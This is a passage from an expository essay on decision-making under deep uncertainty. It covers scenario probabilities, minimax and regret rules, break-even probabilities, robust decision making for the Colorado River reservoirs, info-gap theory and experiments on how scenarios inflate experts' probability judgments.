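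The dispute is therefore now about a new top scenario, which again has no probability. Researchers who want to plan sea walls on a limited budget will have to assign it a probability.

### What a probability can belong to

Part of this quarrel comes from asking for the probability of a story. The authority's worst narrative has five steps. A resistant variant arrives in October, the government announces a lockdown in November, few people obey it, admissions exceed capacity, and oxygen runs short by Christmas. If each step has a 50 per cent chance given the ones before it, the probability of the whole story is

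0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03125

or about 3 per cent. Even at 90 per cent a step, it would be only 59 per cent.

An official who hears that a scenario has a 3 per cent probability may relax, but oxygen could also run short after a variant emerges in December, a severe influenza season or a fire at the supplier. The authority needs the probability of a winter oxygen shortage from any cause, which no single scenario can provide. People can also overestimate a scenario's probability, because vivid detail makes it feel more likely. In Philip Tetlock's experiments, detailed scenarios inflated experts' probability estimates.

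Many combinations of population, technology and policy can produce the same emissions, so van Vuuren and colleagues describe their own storylines as only illustrative. There isn't much point in asking how probable one particular storyline is, but one could sensibly ask how probable it is that emissions in 2100 will exceed today's.

The health authority can likewise estimate the chance that patients will outnumber its 1,000 staffed beds on at least one day before April, and leave the October story without a probability. The story is still useful for finding out which parts of the plan fail.

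### Rougher numbers and ratings of knowledge

The estimate for the class can be a range. Suppose the authority's experts put the chance of a resistant variant at 5 to 20 per cent, and the chance of mass sickness among nurses, if the variant comes, at 40 to 80 per cent. The chance of both then lies between 0.05 × 0.4 and 0.2 × 0.8, or 2 and 16 per cent. This range reflects the experts' uncertainty better than the single figure of 6 per cent that the authority calculated earlier, but after one multiplication its top is eight times its bottom. Combining five such judgements in this way would produce a range too wide to be useful.

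Probability intervals partly answer Shackle's complaint, because their lower ends can add up to less than 100 per cent, which leaves room for outcomes that nobody has listed. However, they are harder to score than single probabilities, and a forecaster can avoid ever being wrong by always answering "between 0 and 100 per cent".

Another option is to place each risk in a band, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) found that 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament became less accurate when rounded to the broad categories that intelligence analysts use. But the tournament's organisers chose questions whose outcomes they thought had a 10 to 90 per cent chance, so the result is weak evidence about rare shocks.

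For rare shocks, probability bands that each cover a factor of ten seem about as fine as the evidence allows. A scale with equal steps would be too coarse, because its lowest step, say 0 to 10 per cent, would include both a 1 in 20 danger and a 1 in 20,000 danger.

Conditional probabilities let scientists estimate what they understand without assigning probabilities to the rest. *Uncertainty ranges for the IPCC SRES scenarios* (2007) gives probabilistic estimates within each storyline, without judging which storylines are more likely. This separates uncertainty about technology or the climate from uncertainty about which path governments will take.

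Readers easily forget the condition, though. In September 2026 Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells wrote in *The New York Times* that current policies give about a 25 per cent chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150. In a companion post Hausfather put the chance at about 70 per cent if governments reverse their policies and support fossil fuels. Pielke (2026), in *Fool Us Once*, objected that the emissions after 2100 come from simple extensions of the scenarios, which nobody designed as plausible futures. If the two paths were the only ones, and *w* were the probability of a reversal, the overall chance would be

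0.25(1 − *w*) + 0.70*w*

The probability could be from 25 to 70 per cent, depending on the weight *w*, and scenarios with stronger climate policy would lower it. Choosing *w* still requires someone to judge the politics. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios from probabilistic IAM simulations* proposes estimating such weights by comparing the scenarios' emissions with those in a large set of simulations, but those simulations also include judgements about politics and technology.

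Planners can also keep the probability and separately rate the knowledge behind it. Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde propose such a rating for scenario planning, drawing on John Maynard Keynes's idea of evidential weight, the amount of relevant evidence behind a judgement. Learning which player is the professional would move Miss Julie's estimate for the third match from 50 per cent almost to 0 or 100, while one more fact about the first match would hardly change her estimate for that one. A low rating therefore suggests that it may be worth paying for more information before spending heavily on a precaution.

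Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde want planners to use evidential weight in stage five of intuitive logics, when the group ranks its clusters by uncertainty. This might have kept the computer failure in the authority's scenarios. If asked for the evidence behind their confidence, the managers might have found only that nobody had broken in since 2017. But the rating depends on people noticing what they don't know, and a group that shares a false theory may think its evidence is excellent.

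For most rare shocks, the authority would learn more from a probability range for the class of outcomes, with a rating of the evidence, than from a percentage or a story alone. An estimate such as "between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, on weak evidence" is enough to rank a danger roughly against others.

### Turning scenarios into questions that forecasters can answer

In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), J. Peter Scoblic and Tetlock propose a way to connect distant scenarios with forecasts that can be scored. They argue that scenarios give officials a view too wide to act on, while a good forecast covers only a narrow question. Even the best forecasters' accuracy falls towards that of random guessing for events three to five years away.

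Their solution is to write a cluster of short-term questions for each scenario, whose answers would show whether events are moving towards it. They use RAND's four scenarios for China in 2050, called triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. The questions for the triumphant scenario include whether China's economy will grow by more than 10 per cent in 2023 and whether it will control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020. Each question must be so exact that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. Officials can react when the forecasts shift, before any of the events has happened.

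The value of a question depends on how differently the scenarios would answer it. Suppose an analyst gives the triumphant path a 25 per cent chance, and thinks that growth above 10 per cent has a 20 per cent chance on that path and a 2 per cent chance otherwise. By Bayes' rule, a "yes" would raise the triumphant path to

(0.25 × 0.20) ÷ (0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.02) ≈ 0.77

but a "no" would lower it only to 21 per cent. China's official growth in 2023 was about 5 per cent, so the analyst would have learned very little. A cluster needs many questions because most of them will turn out this way. Forecasters' answers to the questions can be scored, but the analyst's 20 and 2 per cent cannot, and the whole update depends on them.

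*Future Indices*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, describes the centre's pilot project Foretell, which built on broad scenarios about technology and security by asking a crowd to forecast specific near-term questions. AI systems can now write and resolve good forecasting questions automatically, so large clusters of questions take much less work to maintain.

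The harder task is finding events that precede a shock. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* concedes that short-run forecasts help only if the events being forecast are real precursors and point to something one can do. It therefore proposes tournaments that reward people for discovering early-warning indicators as well as for predicting them. The AI dispute described earlier shows how hard such indicators are to find, since the best short-term question the participants found would barely have narrowed the gap between them. Some shocks, such as a large earthquake or the escape of a virus from a laboratory, may give no useful warning.

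In 1941 a cluster might have included questions about whether Japan would occupy southern Indochina and whether the United States would cut off oil to Japan. Both happened that summer, and an admiral who followed the forecasts would have had good reason to think war more likely. But he could not have learned from them whether it would begin in Hawaii or the Philippines. He would still have needed something like Ridgway's war game to see how his plans would fare if the battleships were lost on the first day.

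## Choosing a policy without probabilities

Ridgway's war game could have shown the admiral which plans would fail, but he would still have had to decide how much to spend on precautions. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for making such a choice without estimating how likely each scenario is.

Suppose a health ministry must choose one of three policies for the next ten years. It can do nothing. It can pay for general preparedness, such as spare beds, protective equipment and laboratories, which helps against any pandemic. Or it can buy an influenza programme of drugs and vaccine contracts, which works better against influenza but does nothing against other diseases. The table shows invented figures for the total loss in billions of pounds, including the cost of the policy.

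| Policy | No shock | Influenza pandemic | Novel pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| General preparedness | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Influenza programme | 20 | 40 | 220 |

Each policy beats each of the others in at least one column, so the ministry can't discard any of them without a further rule.

### Worst loss, regret and equal weights

The most cautious rule, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, is to choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. The worst-case losses are 200 for doing nothing, 105 for general preparedness and 220 for the influenza programme, so a ministry that follows the rule chooses general preparedness.

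Another statistician, Leonard Savage, proposed comparing regrets. Regret is the gap between a policy's result in a given future and the best result available in that future. In an influenza pandemic, doing nothing leads to a loss of 200 and the smallest possible loss is 40, so doing nothing has a regret of 160.

| Policy | No shock | Influenza pandemic | Novel pathogen | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
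| Do nothing | 0 | 160 | 95 | 160 |
| General preparedness | 5 | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| Influenza programme | 20 | 0 | 115 | 115 |

Savage's rule is to choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which is again general preparedness. The ministry could also weight the three scenarios equally and compare average losses. The average loss is 133 for doing nothing, 72 for general preparedness and 93 for the influenza programme, so general preparedness is the best policy under all three rules.

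The rules also agree on a policy if nobody at the ministry thinks of a novel pathogen, but it is a different one. Without that column, the influenza programme has the lowest worst-case loss (40, against 105 for general preparedness), the lowest maximum regret (20 against 65) and the lowest average loss (30 against 55). The costs and the damage from influenza are unchanged, so the different answer comes from the list of scenarios. The ministry cannot tell from the rules' agreement that the list is incomplete. Britain's influenza-centred planning before COVID-19 suggests that real governments can make this mistake.

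The result of equal weighting also depends on how finely the ministry divides the scenarios, as it did for the health authority. If officials split the influenza column into three strains with identical losses, the influenza programme has the lowest average loss, at 72 against 85. Splitting a column does not change the worst loss or the largest regret.

Adding a policy to the comparison can change the regret of the others, even if the ministry doesn't choose it. Suppose a new vaccine technology would cut the loss from a novel pathogen to 10. The largest regret from doing nothing rises to 190, and the influenza programme's rises to 210. Doing nothing now ranks above the influenza programme, although it ranked below it before and neither policy's losses have changed. This is awkward if officials use regret to rank all the policies, perhaps because they expect the treasury to refuse the first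 choice.

### The probability at which a precaution pays for itself

The ministry could instead ask how likely a pandemic would have to be for general preparedness to be worth its cost. Let *p* be the chance of a pandemic of either kind during the ten years. Doing nothing loses 200*p* on average. General preparedness loses 5 if no pandemic comes and 105 if one does, so its average loss is 5(1 − *p*) + 105*p*, or 5 + 100*p*. The two policies are equally good when

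200*p* = 5 + 100*p*, which gives *p* = 0.05

Above this break-even probability of 5 per cent, general preparedness is the better choice. The same calculation works for any single precaution:

break-even probability = *c* ÷ (*c* + *s*)

Here *c* is the precaution's cost if the shock doesn't happen, and *s* is its net saving if the shock does. For general preparedness this is 5 ÷ (5 + 95).

Judging whether a probability is above or below 5 per cent is easier than estimating the probability itself. If one expert puts the chance of a pandemic at 10 per cent and another puts it at 60, both estimates favour general preparedness, so the ministry doesn't need to find out who is right. It would need to settle the disagreement only if someone put the chance below 5 per cent.

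The historical record is sometimes enough to choose a policy. Influenza pandemics since 1900 are consistent with a rate of roughly 1 to 8 per cent a year. Even at 1 per cent, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent. If any influenza pandemic would cause the losses in the table, the ministry should pay for general preparedness. But if only a pandemic as deadly as the one in 1918 would cause them, the annual rate could be anywhere from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 23. The ten-year chance would then be between 0.2 and 36 per cent, and the record is not enough to tell whether it is above or below 5 per cent.

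The threshold also depends on the loss estimates. If general preparedness saved only 20 in a pandemic instead of 95, the break-even probability would be 5 ÷ 25, or 20 per cent. A dispute about how likely a pandemic is can therefore become a dispute about how well masks and spare beds work. This is usually an improvement, because researchers can study both between pandemics. The calculation also treats a loss of 200 as twice as bad as a loss of 100. A ministry that considers it worse than that, because it could bring down the health service, should act at a probability somewhat below 5 per cent.

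Choosing between general preparedness and the influenza programme takes two probabilities. If *f* is the chance of an influenza pandemic and *n* the chance of a novel pathogen, with at most one of them occurring, the influenza programme has the smaller average loss when

*f* > 0.1875 + 1.25*n*

So even if a novel pathogen were impossible, the influenza programme would be the better buy only if the chance of influenza were above about 19 per cent. Once the novel pathogen was off the list, all three rules selected that programme whatever the chance of influenza. At 3 per cent a year, influenza has a 26 per cent chance over ten years, and the influenza programme is the better buy only if the chance of a novel pathogen over that period is below about 6 per cent. If COVID-19 is counted as the only such pandemic since 1900, the record would suggest a chance of about 8 per cent a decade. That estimate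 is too close to 6 per cent, and rests on too few cases, for the ministry to be confident either way.

### Testing policies in thousands of simulated futures

Three columns describe a pandemic's possible effects only crudely, because the damage depends on how fast the disease spreads, how many patients it kills, how soon a vaccine arrives and whether people obey restrictions. Robust decision making, a method that RAND researchers developed, replaces the columns with hundreds or thousands of simulated futures. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes the method as a cycle of four steps.

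First, the people involved agree on the candidate policies, the goals, the uncertainties and a computer model that links them. The choice of goal can change which policy looks most robust. If the ministry in the example accepts losses up to 110, general preparedness looks most robust because it is acceptable in all three scenarios. If the ministry accepts losses only up to 50, the influenza programme looks most robust because it is acceptable in two scenarios and each of the other policies in only one.

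Next, the computer tests every policy under many combinations of assumptions. Analysts choose a wide range of combinations to find conditions under which each policy might fail, without claiming that these conditions are likely. An experiment on managing a fishery suggests that leaving out probabilities may also make people choose more cautiously.

The third step is scenario discovery, in which an algorithm looks for a short description of the futures where a policy fails. Suppose general preparedness misses its goal in 100 of 1,000 simulated futures. The algorithm might find that most of these failures have two things in common: a vaccine takes more than nine months, and each infected person infects more than three others. If 90 of the 1,000 futures meet both conditions and the policy fails in 72 of them, the description has

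coverage = 72 ÷ 100 = 72 per cent

density = 72 ÷ 90 = 80 per cent

Coverage is the share of all failures that fall within the description, and density is the share of futures within the description that are failures. A broad description such as "a pandemic occurs" might cover every failure but also many futures in which the policy works. A narrow description can include only failures but leave out most of them.

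A widely used algorithm for this, the patient rule induction method, starts with a box that contains every future. It tries trimming a thin slice from each side, such as the futures with the fastest vaccines, and keeps the cut that leaves the highest share of failures in the box. Then it trims again. The method is "patient" because it cuts thin slices, so one bad cut removes little.

The results can be hard to use. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a guide to free software for this work, repeats an analysis by Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert, who introduced the approach. Of 882 simulated cases, 89 were of interest. One box contained 45 of these and no others, so its density was 100 per cent and its coverage 51 per cent. But it restricted six of the model's inputs, and few officials could keep six conditions in mind or recognise them as a story. Analysts therefore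 also consider how easy a box is to interpret. In slides on the website of Cambridge Judge Business School (2020), Lempert explains that the algorithm produces several boxes with different trade-offs between density, coverage and ease of interpretation.

Lempert also argues that scenarios should be derived from the analysis rather than chosen beforehand. In intuitive logics, the group picks its two axes before anyone tests a policy, and may pick two that don't affect the decision. Scenario discovery selects the conditions under which the policy fails. It can find a dangerous combination of conditions that no participant thought important, but only if someone included those conditions in the model.

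In the fourth step, decision-makers compare the policies' costs and benefits and revise them. Because slow vaccines are the weak point, the ministry could add a standby vaccine factory and run the 1,000 futures again. It would keep the factory if it prevented enough failures to justify its price. According to *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*, decision-makers can repeat the cycle until they find a robust policy that is good enough, though it may not be the best possible.

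### A test on the Colorado River

The US government used these methods in 2026 for a decision about how to operate Lake Powell and Lake Mead, the Colorado River's two main reservoirs. The decision affects about 40 million people. The existing rules were about to expire, and the river basin had been in drought for a quarter of a century. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams, had found that its earlier risk projections did not convey the danger and were partly why there was too little protection.

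In the January draft of its study, the Bureau of Reclamation tested each policy in 1,200 futures, which combined 400 possible sequences of river flow with three starting levels for the reservoirs. The bureau's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), an appendix on decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU), measures robustness as the percentage of futures in which a policy meets a goal. An important goal was to keep Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month. Ten feet below that level, the dam can no longer generate electricity and may not reliably release water downstream.

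For scenario discovery, the bureau tried 15 measures of river flow one at a time to keep the results easy to understand. It set each cut-off so that about 90 per cent of the futures classed as safe met the goal, which meant that roughly one in ten failed.

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Final Environmental Impact Statement* (July 2026) compares six policies, four of which are in the table. The percentages cover 2027 to 2039. The last column gives an average flow for 2027–2036, in millions of acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is about 1,200 cubic metres). At or below that flow, Lake Powell would probably fall under 3,500 feet at least once.

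| Policy | Futures in which Lake Powell stays above 3,500 feet | Futures in which Lake Mead stays above 975 feet | Flow at which Lake Powell is vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action (a return to the rules before 2007) | 4% | 32% | 19.6 |
| Supply Driven (releases follow recent river flow) | 35% | 69% or 81%, depending on who bears the cuts | 12.5 |
| Preferred | 58% | 72% | 10.1 |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 94% | 77% | 8.1 |

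The driest ten years on record, from 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million acre-feet. A repeat would probably bring Lake Powell below 3,500 feet under the Supply Driven policy but not under the preferred one. But the bureau estimates that the ten years to 2026 will average about 11.5 million acre-feet, which is closer to the preferred policy's limit.

The government did not choose the policy that protected Lake Powell best. The version of its preferred policy that the bureau modelled allows cuts in water deliveries of up to 3.6 million acre-feet a year, compared with 4 million under Maximum Operational Flexibility, and its cuts are smaller on average than those of the most protective policies. In the driest group of futures, Lake Mead was below 975 feet in about half of all months or more, even under the three policies that relied on the largest cuts. The analysis showed how protecting the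 reservoirs in more futures required larger cuts, but officials still had to decide how large a cut to accept.

The analysis also didn't produce agreement. Advocates of robust decision making hope that people who disagree about the future can still agree on a policy that works in many futures. The seven states that share the river had access to the models, training and a public website for designing their own policies, but after four years of talks they had not agreed on long-term rules. They had to decide who would get less water, and a better understanding of the drought doesn't settle that.

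This is also a favourable case for the method, because the Colorado has flow records going back to 1906 and the bureau has a detailed model of the river's reservoirs. A ministry planning for a novel pathogen has much less information, and if its model of transmission is wrong, running the simulation 1,200 times will not correct the error.

### Plans that change at a trigger point

An adaptive plan lets a policy change over time. It sets out a first step, the indicators to watch, and the actions to take when an indicator passes a set value, called a trigger point. In the adaptive pathways approach, planners estimate when each measure will stop being adequate and map the measures that could follow it. In a coastal example from the U.S. Climate Resilience Toolkit, land use will eventually have to change, but pumps can delay the need for that.

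The U.S. government chose a ten-year framework for the Colorado River and expects to issue new operating rules under it every two years. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) announced the first set on 21 August, a few weeks after Lake Powell and Lake Mead began hitting record lows. The framework requires consultation about further action if projections put Lake Powell below 3,500 feet or Lake Mead below 1,000 feet. This trigger is fairly weak because it requires the parties to talk but doesn't specify what they will do.

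The health ministry could also adapt. Suppose that for an extra 3 it can keep an option to convert general preparedness into a large influenza programme as soon as doctors find a new strain spreading between people. If the conversion happens in time, the loss from an influenza pandemic is 60 instead of 105. If it happens too late, or the pandemic is something else, the ministry has wasted the 3. The option reduces the average loss if

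45*fs* > 3(1 − *fs*), or *fs* > 0.0625

where *f* is the chance of an influenza pandemic and *s* the chance that the conversion is in time. If influenza has a 26 per cent chance, the option is worth buying when the warning would come early enough at least about one time in four.

Timing is the main difficulty with sudden shocks. If infections double every three days, a two-week delay in the trigger means about 25 times as many infections. A more sensitive trigger gives earlier warning but causes more false alarms, and after a few of those a government may stop acting on the trigger.

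Researchers have tested triggers in pandemic simulations. RAND's *Reopening Under Uncertainty* stress-tested California's COVID-19 reopening plan in search of robust strategies, to its authors' knowledge the first attempt to do so. *Reopening California* (Nascimento de Lima, Lempert and colleagues, 2021) compared 78 strategies under a wide range of assumptions. It looked for strategies that no alternative could beat on one goal, such as reducing deaths or days of restrictions, without doing worse on another. *Robust Decision Making in Health Policy* (2022), a RAND dissertation that includes this work, concludes that adaptive reopening plans beat non-adaptive ones. The simulations are good evidence about the logic of the plans but weaker evidence about how governments would carry them out, because simulated governments tighten restrictions on the day the rule requires and real ones may delay.

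### Whoever imagines the worst case

Anyone who can add a scenario has a great deal of influence over what worst-case rules recommend. Suppose general preparedness includes laboratories that study dangerous viruses, and an opponent of the policy adds a scenario in which a virus leaks from one of them, although nobody has shown that the chance of a leak is even one in a million. The opponent puts the loss at 300 under general preparedness, 0 under doing nothing and 20 under the influenza programme. General preparedness now has the largest worst loss and the largest regret. Wald's rule switches to doing nothing, with a worst loss of 200, and Savage's switches to the influenza programme, with a largest regret of 115.

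Defenders can reply that planners should admit only plausible scenarios. But judging plausibility means roughly judging likelihood, and the opponent may simply judge differently.

A better reply is to calculate how likely the new scenario would have to be to change the decision. If a pandemic has a 26 per cent chance, general preparedness still beats doing nothing unless the leak has more than about a 7 per cent chance over the ten years. The opponent then has to defend a probability that high, and can't win just by making the story more frightening. Small probabilities remain a problem when the imagined loss is enormous, because hardly anyone can judge by intuition whether a chance exceeds a very low threshold. If the loss from the leak were 300,000 instead of 300, a chance of only about 1 in 14,000 would be enough to reverse the choice.

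A single frightening scenario has less influence on robust decision making, because one terrible future among 1,200 barely changes the percentage of futures in which a policy succeeds. But if that future could really happen and would destroy the health service, a percentage is a poor way to represent it.

### How probabilities come back in

Critics of non-probabilistic methods object that choosing which futures to simulate amounts to assuming a hidden probability distribution. For example, an analyst who varies a disease's fatality rate from 0.1 to 3 per cent has treated 10 per cent as impossible. Scoring policies by counting simulated futures also gives each future within that range equal weight.

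The loss table shows how this can change the answer. Suppose the ministry considers a policy acceptable when its regret is at most 20. General preparedness is then acceptable in futures with no shock or a novel pathogen, and the influenza programme is acceptable in futures with no shock or an influenza pandemic. If analysts simulate 400 futures with no shock, 350 with influenza and 250 with a novel pathogen, the influenza programme is acceptable in 750 and general preparedness in 650. If they swap the numbers for the two diseases, general preparedness is acceptable in 750 and the influenza programme in 650, so the policy that appears more robust is the one suited to the disease they simulated more often.

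The bureau warns in its appendix that conventional risk percentages can be highly sensitive to the flow sequences analysts choose. Robustness percentages have the same weakness, although the bureau designed its 400 sequences to cover a broad range without large gaps. The bureau uses robustness percentages mainly to rank policies, but the ministry's example shows that a ranking can also depend on the sample.

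Readers also tend to take such percentages as probabilities. In its final statement, the Bureau of Reclamation takes a higher percentage to mean that Lake Powell is more likely to stay high enough for the dam to generate electricity. It also calls the preferred policy "reasonably unlikely" to be vulnerable in the next ten years, yet Lake Powell falls below 3,500 feet under that policy in 42 per cent of the modelled futures through 2039. Both can be true only if the dry futures are less likely than their share of the sample, which is a judgement about probability.

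The bureau bases that judgement on the record from 1906 to 2025, in which no decade was dry enough to reach the limit. That record contains only twelve separate decades. By the earlier calculation for a clean record, twelve decades without the event are compatible with a chance of up to about 22 per cent per decade, even if the climate is not changing. There is some extra reassurance in that none of the measured flows came very close to the limit, but the river is getting drier.

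The stronger defence of the method is that its most useful result, the description of when a policy fails, depends little on the mix of futures simulated. If the bureau had simulated twice as many dry futures, it would still be roughly true that the preferred policy tends to fail when the ten-year flow falls to 10.1 million acre-feet. The exact cut-off might move, because the 90 per cent accuracy rule depends on the sample, but the physical limits of the reservoir would not. Hydrologists who disagree about the climate can all use this result with their own probabilities.

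Analysts can also do this openly by calculating which policy is best at each probability of the troublesome scenario. This gives a break-even probability, as in the ministry's comparison with doing nothing, except that here analysts used a computer to help find the scenario. They therefore still use probabilities, but only late in the process and only for the few conditions that affect the choice.

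### Info-gap theory and the first guess

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed another approach, info-gap theory, which starts from a best estimate and measures how wrong it can be before a policy gives an unacceptable result. The policy that tolerates the largest error is the most robust. Suppose the ministry's best estimate is a 2 per cent chance of a pandemic, and it will accept an average loss of up to 15. Doing nothing stays within that limit until the chance reaches 7.5 per cent, an error of 5.5 percentage points. General preparedness stays within it until the chance reaches 10 per cent, an error of 8 points. Under info-gap theory, the ministry would therefore choose general preparedness, although doing nothing has the smaller average loss at the best estimate, 4 compared with 7.

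The preferred policy depends on the acceptable loss. If the ministry tolerates a loss of only 8, doing nothing stays within that limit for errors of up to 2 points and general preparedness for errors of up to 1, so the preference reverses. Supporters see this as useful because officials must state what result they need before they compare policies.

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, the theory's most persistent critic, argues that it applies Wald's worst-case rule only near a guess, which under severe uncertainty may be far from the truth. The search moves outward from the guess and stops at the first failure, so it doesn't test how a policy performs farther away.

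Info-gap theory can lead to a bad choice. Suppose the ministry guesses that a new disease will kill 1 per cent of those it infects. Policy A works for any fatality rate up to 3 per cent and fails above that. Policy B fails between 1.5 and 2 per cent, perhaps because people think the disease is too mild to justify obeying restrictions, but works at every other rate up to 30 per cent. Info-gap theory ranks A higher because A works as long as the guess is off by no more than 2 percentage points, while B can fail if the guess is off by more than half a point. But if the disease kills 10 per cent of those it infects, A fails and B works.

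Ben-Haim and other defenders reply that the theory sets no limit on how far the search can go. This is true, and a policy that never fails will be tested at any distance, but policy B's search still ends at 1.5 per cent. Defenders can also argue that the best estimate usually rests on some evidence, so small errors deserve more attention than large ones. This is reasonable for a hospital generator with years of maintenance records, but it assumes that the truth is more likely to lie near the guess than far from it, which is a judgement about probability. For a pathogen that nobody has seen, the ministry would do better to repeat the search from several very different guesses, or to sample the whole range, as robust decision making does.

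## Experiments on how scenarios change judgment and choice

If the admiral of 1940 had worked through Ridgway's war game, he might have become less sure of his plans, thought an attack more likely, or moved his ships. Any of these could happen without the others, so researchers have to measure them separately, but they have run few experiments of this kind. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) mentions 23 ways of creating scenarios and says that researchers have tested few of them.

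### Whether scenarios make people less sure

In 1993 Paul Schoemaker, a management scholar, published two experiments on whether scenarios widen the range in which people expect a number to fall. According to *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014), MBA students chose their own strategic issues and forecast related figures, such as a profit margin or a market share, with a range around each forecast. After using scenarios, they gave wider ranges.

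Wider ranges would usually be an improvement, because people tend to give ranges that are too narrow. But Schoemaker had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges only because they were asked the same question twice and took that as a sign that their first answers were too confident.

Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, gave 186 psychology undergraduates one scenario, two scenarios or none, then asked them to forecast figures such as world population or Chicago's murder rate over the next fifty years. Those who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who read none. Planners write several scenarios partly to prevent overconfidence, but participants who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

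The two results may be compatible. Kuhn and Sniezek distinguished confidence in a forecast from uncertainty about the figure, and the number and type of scenarios did affect the uncertainty. After reading two accounts of population growth, a student could give a wider range and still feel better informed, and so more confident. Phadnis and colleagues offer other explanations, including that there was no control group and that Schoemaker's students knew more about what they were forecasting.

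Hu and Simmons (2019) also found that considering more outcomes can increase overconfidence. In ten studies, people predicted the results of sports games or the preferences of other participants. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, stating how likely every possible outcome was usually made people more overconfident, apparently because it reinforced what they already believed. Participants didn't read or write stories, so these studies don't test scenario planning, but they cast doubt on the idea that considering a full list of possibilities is enough to reduce overconfidence.

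Schoemaker's explanation was that scenarios widened the ranges by using one bias to counteract another. People often judge a detailed story more likely than one of its parts, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. A convincing story about a price war could therefore make a very low profit margin seem more credible than it should, and a student who had ignored low margins would extend the range to include it.

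Derbyshire and colleagues ran a similar experiment and could not reproduce Schoemaker's finding that scenarios widen people's ranges. They also count the field studies by Phadnis and colleagues as a failure to reproduce it. This is less convincing, because the experts in those studies said how sure they were that an agency should make an investment rather than giving a range around a number, and they read finished scenarios instead of writing their own. Still, the evidence for the finding is thin. People also gave wider ranges when asked for "surprising" values, but that was an effect of the question's wording.

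### Why a story makes its outcome seem likelier

Philip Tetlock tested how scenarios affect probability estimates in the research for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He asked political experts to imagine many ways in which Canada might break up and the Japanese economy might develop. The economist Bryan Caplan summarises the results in *Mind Wide Open*. Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100 per cent. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158 per cent. The experts had also raised their probabilities for events that did not happen.

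A theory of judgement that Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994 can explain totals like this. In their support theory, as *Variants of uncertainty influence extremity of probability judgments* sets it out, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events. Each description *A* has a support value *s*(*A*), which stands for all the evidence that a person feels there is for it. The judged probability is

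*P*(*A*) = *s*(*A*) ÷ [*s*(*A*) + *s*(not *A*)]

Canada might stay united, lose only Quebec, or fragment entirely. If each future has a support of 1 when described in a few words, each gets a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or 33 per cent, and the total is correctly 100 per cent. An expert then spends an hour on one of the futures, and its support rises to 2. The other two are still vague and have a combined support of 2, so the expert gives the first future 2 ÷ (2 + 2), or 50 per cent. An expert who goes through all three in this way ends up with a total of 150 per cent.

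A scenario can make a future seem more likely for two reasons. First, breaking the future into particular cases, which psychologists call unpacking, reminds people of routes they had overlooked. For example, "Canada breaks up" becomes a vote in Quebec, a dispute over the national debt, and Alberta turning to the United States. Unpacking can therefore correct a real oversight. Second, a story makes its outcome easy to imagine, and people treat that ease as a sign that the outcome is likely. This is poor evidence about probability, because a story can make almost any event easy to imagine.

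Rescaling the answers to add up to 100 per cent doesn't correct the distortion. All the figures here except the total of 158 are invented.

| Future | Before the exercise | After the exercise | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays united | 80% | 79% | 50% |
| Quebec alone leaves | 15% | 47% | 30% |
| The country fragments | 5% | 32% | 20% |
| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% |

The rescaled probabilities are consistent, but the most extreme future now has four times its earlier probability, even though the expert has learned nothing new about Canada.

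Some of Tetlock's experts did something similar when he pointed out their mistake. According to *Expert Political Judgment*, Steve LeCompte's review of the book, "hedgehogs", Tetlock's name for people who explain most things by one big theory, tended to return to their original probabilities. "Foxes", who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better, moved towards the proportions they had reached during the exercise.

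Foxes were also more susceptible to the inflation. According to LeCompte, it was stronger for specialists than for people from other fields, for stories of change than for stories of continuity, and for more detailed scenarios. Specialists presumably know more facts from which to build a convincing story. This is a problem for scenario workshops, which tend to invite open-minded experts and ask them for detailed stories of change.

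The evidence that the exercise made forecasts less accurate is weaker than the evidence that it made them inconsistent. Caplan reports the loss of accuracy without qualification, while LeCompte calls the evidence for it limited. The exercise covered only two topics, and one of them, Canada, is a poor example of a false alarm because Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty in 1995 by only about one percentage point. Raising the probability of a rare event improves a forecast if the original estimate was too low.

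After an event, people tend to remember their own forecasts as more accurate than they were. Tetlock partly corrected this error by having experts consider scenarios in which events had gone differently. That could help a government reviewing its decisions after a disaster. However, imagining alternative histories also led the experts to give probabilities that added up to well over 100 per cent.

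### Scenario training in a forecasting tournament

A much larger experiment by Tetlock and others gave a more favourable result. Their team, the Good Judgment Project, competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the American intelligence agencies. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that in the first year, 2011–12, the team randomly assigned about 1,600 forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Some forecasters worked alone, some worked alone but could see how others' forecasts were distributed, and some worked in teams.

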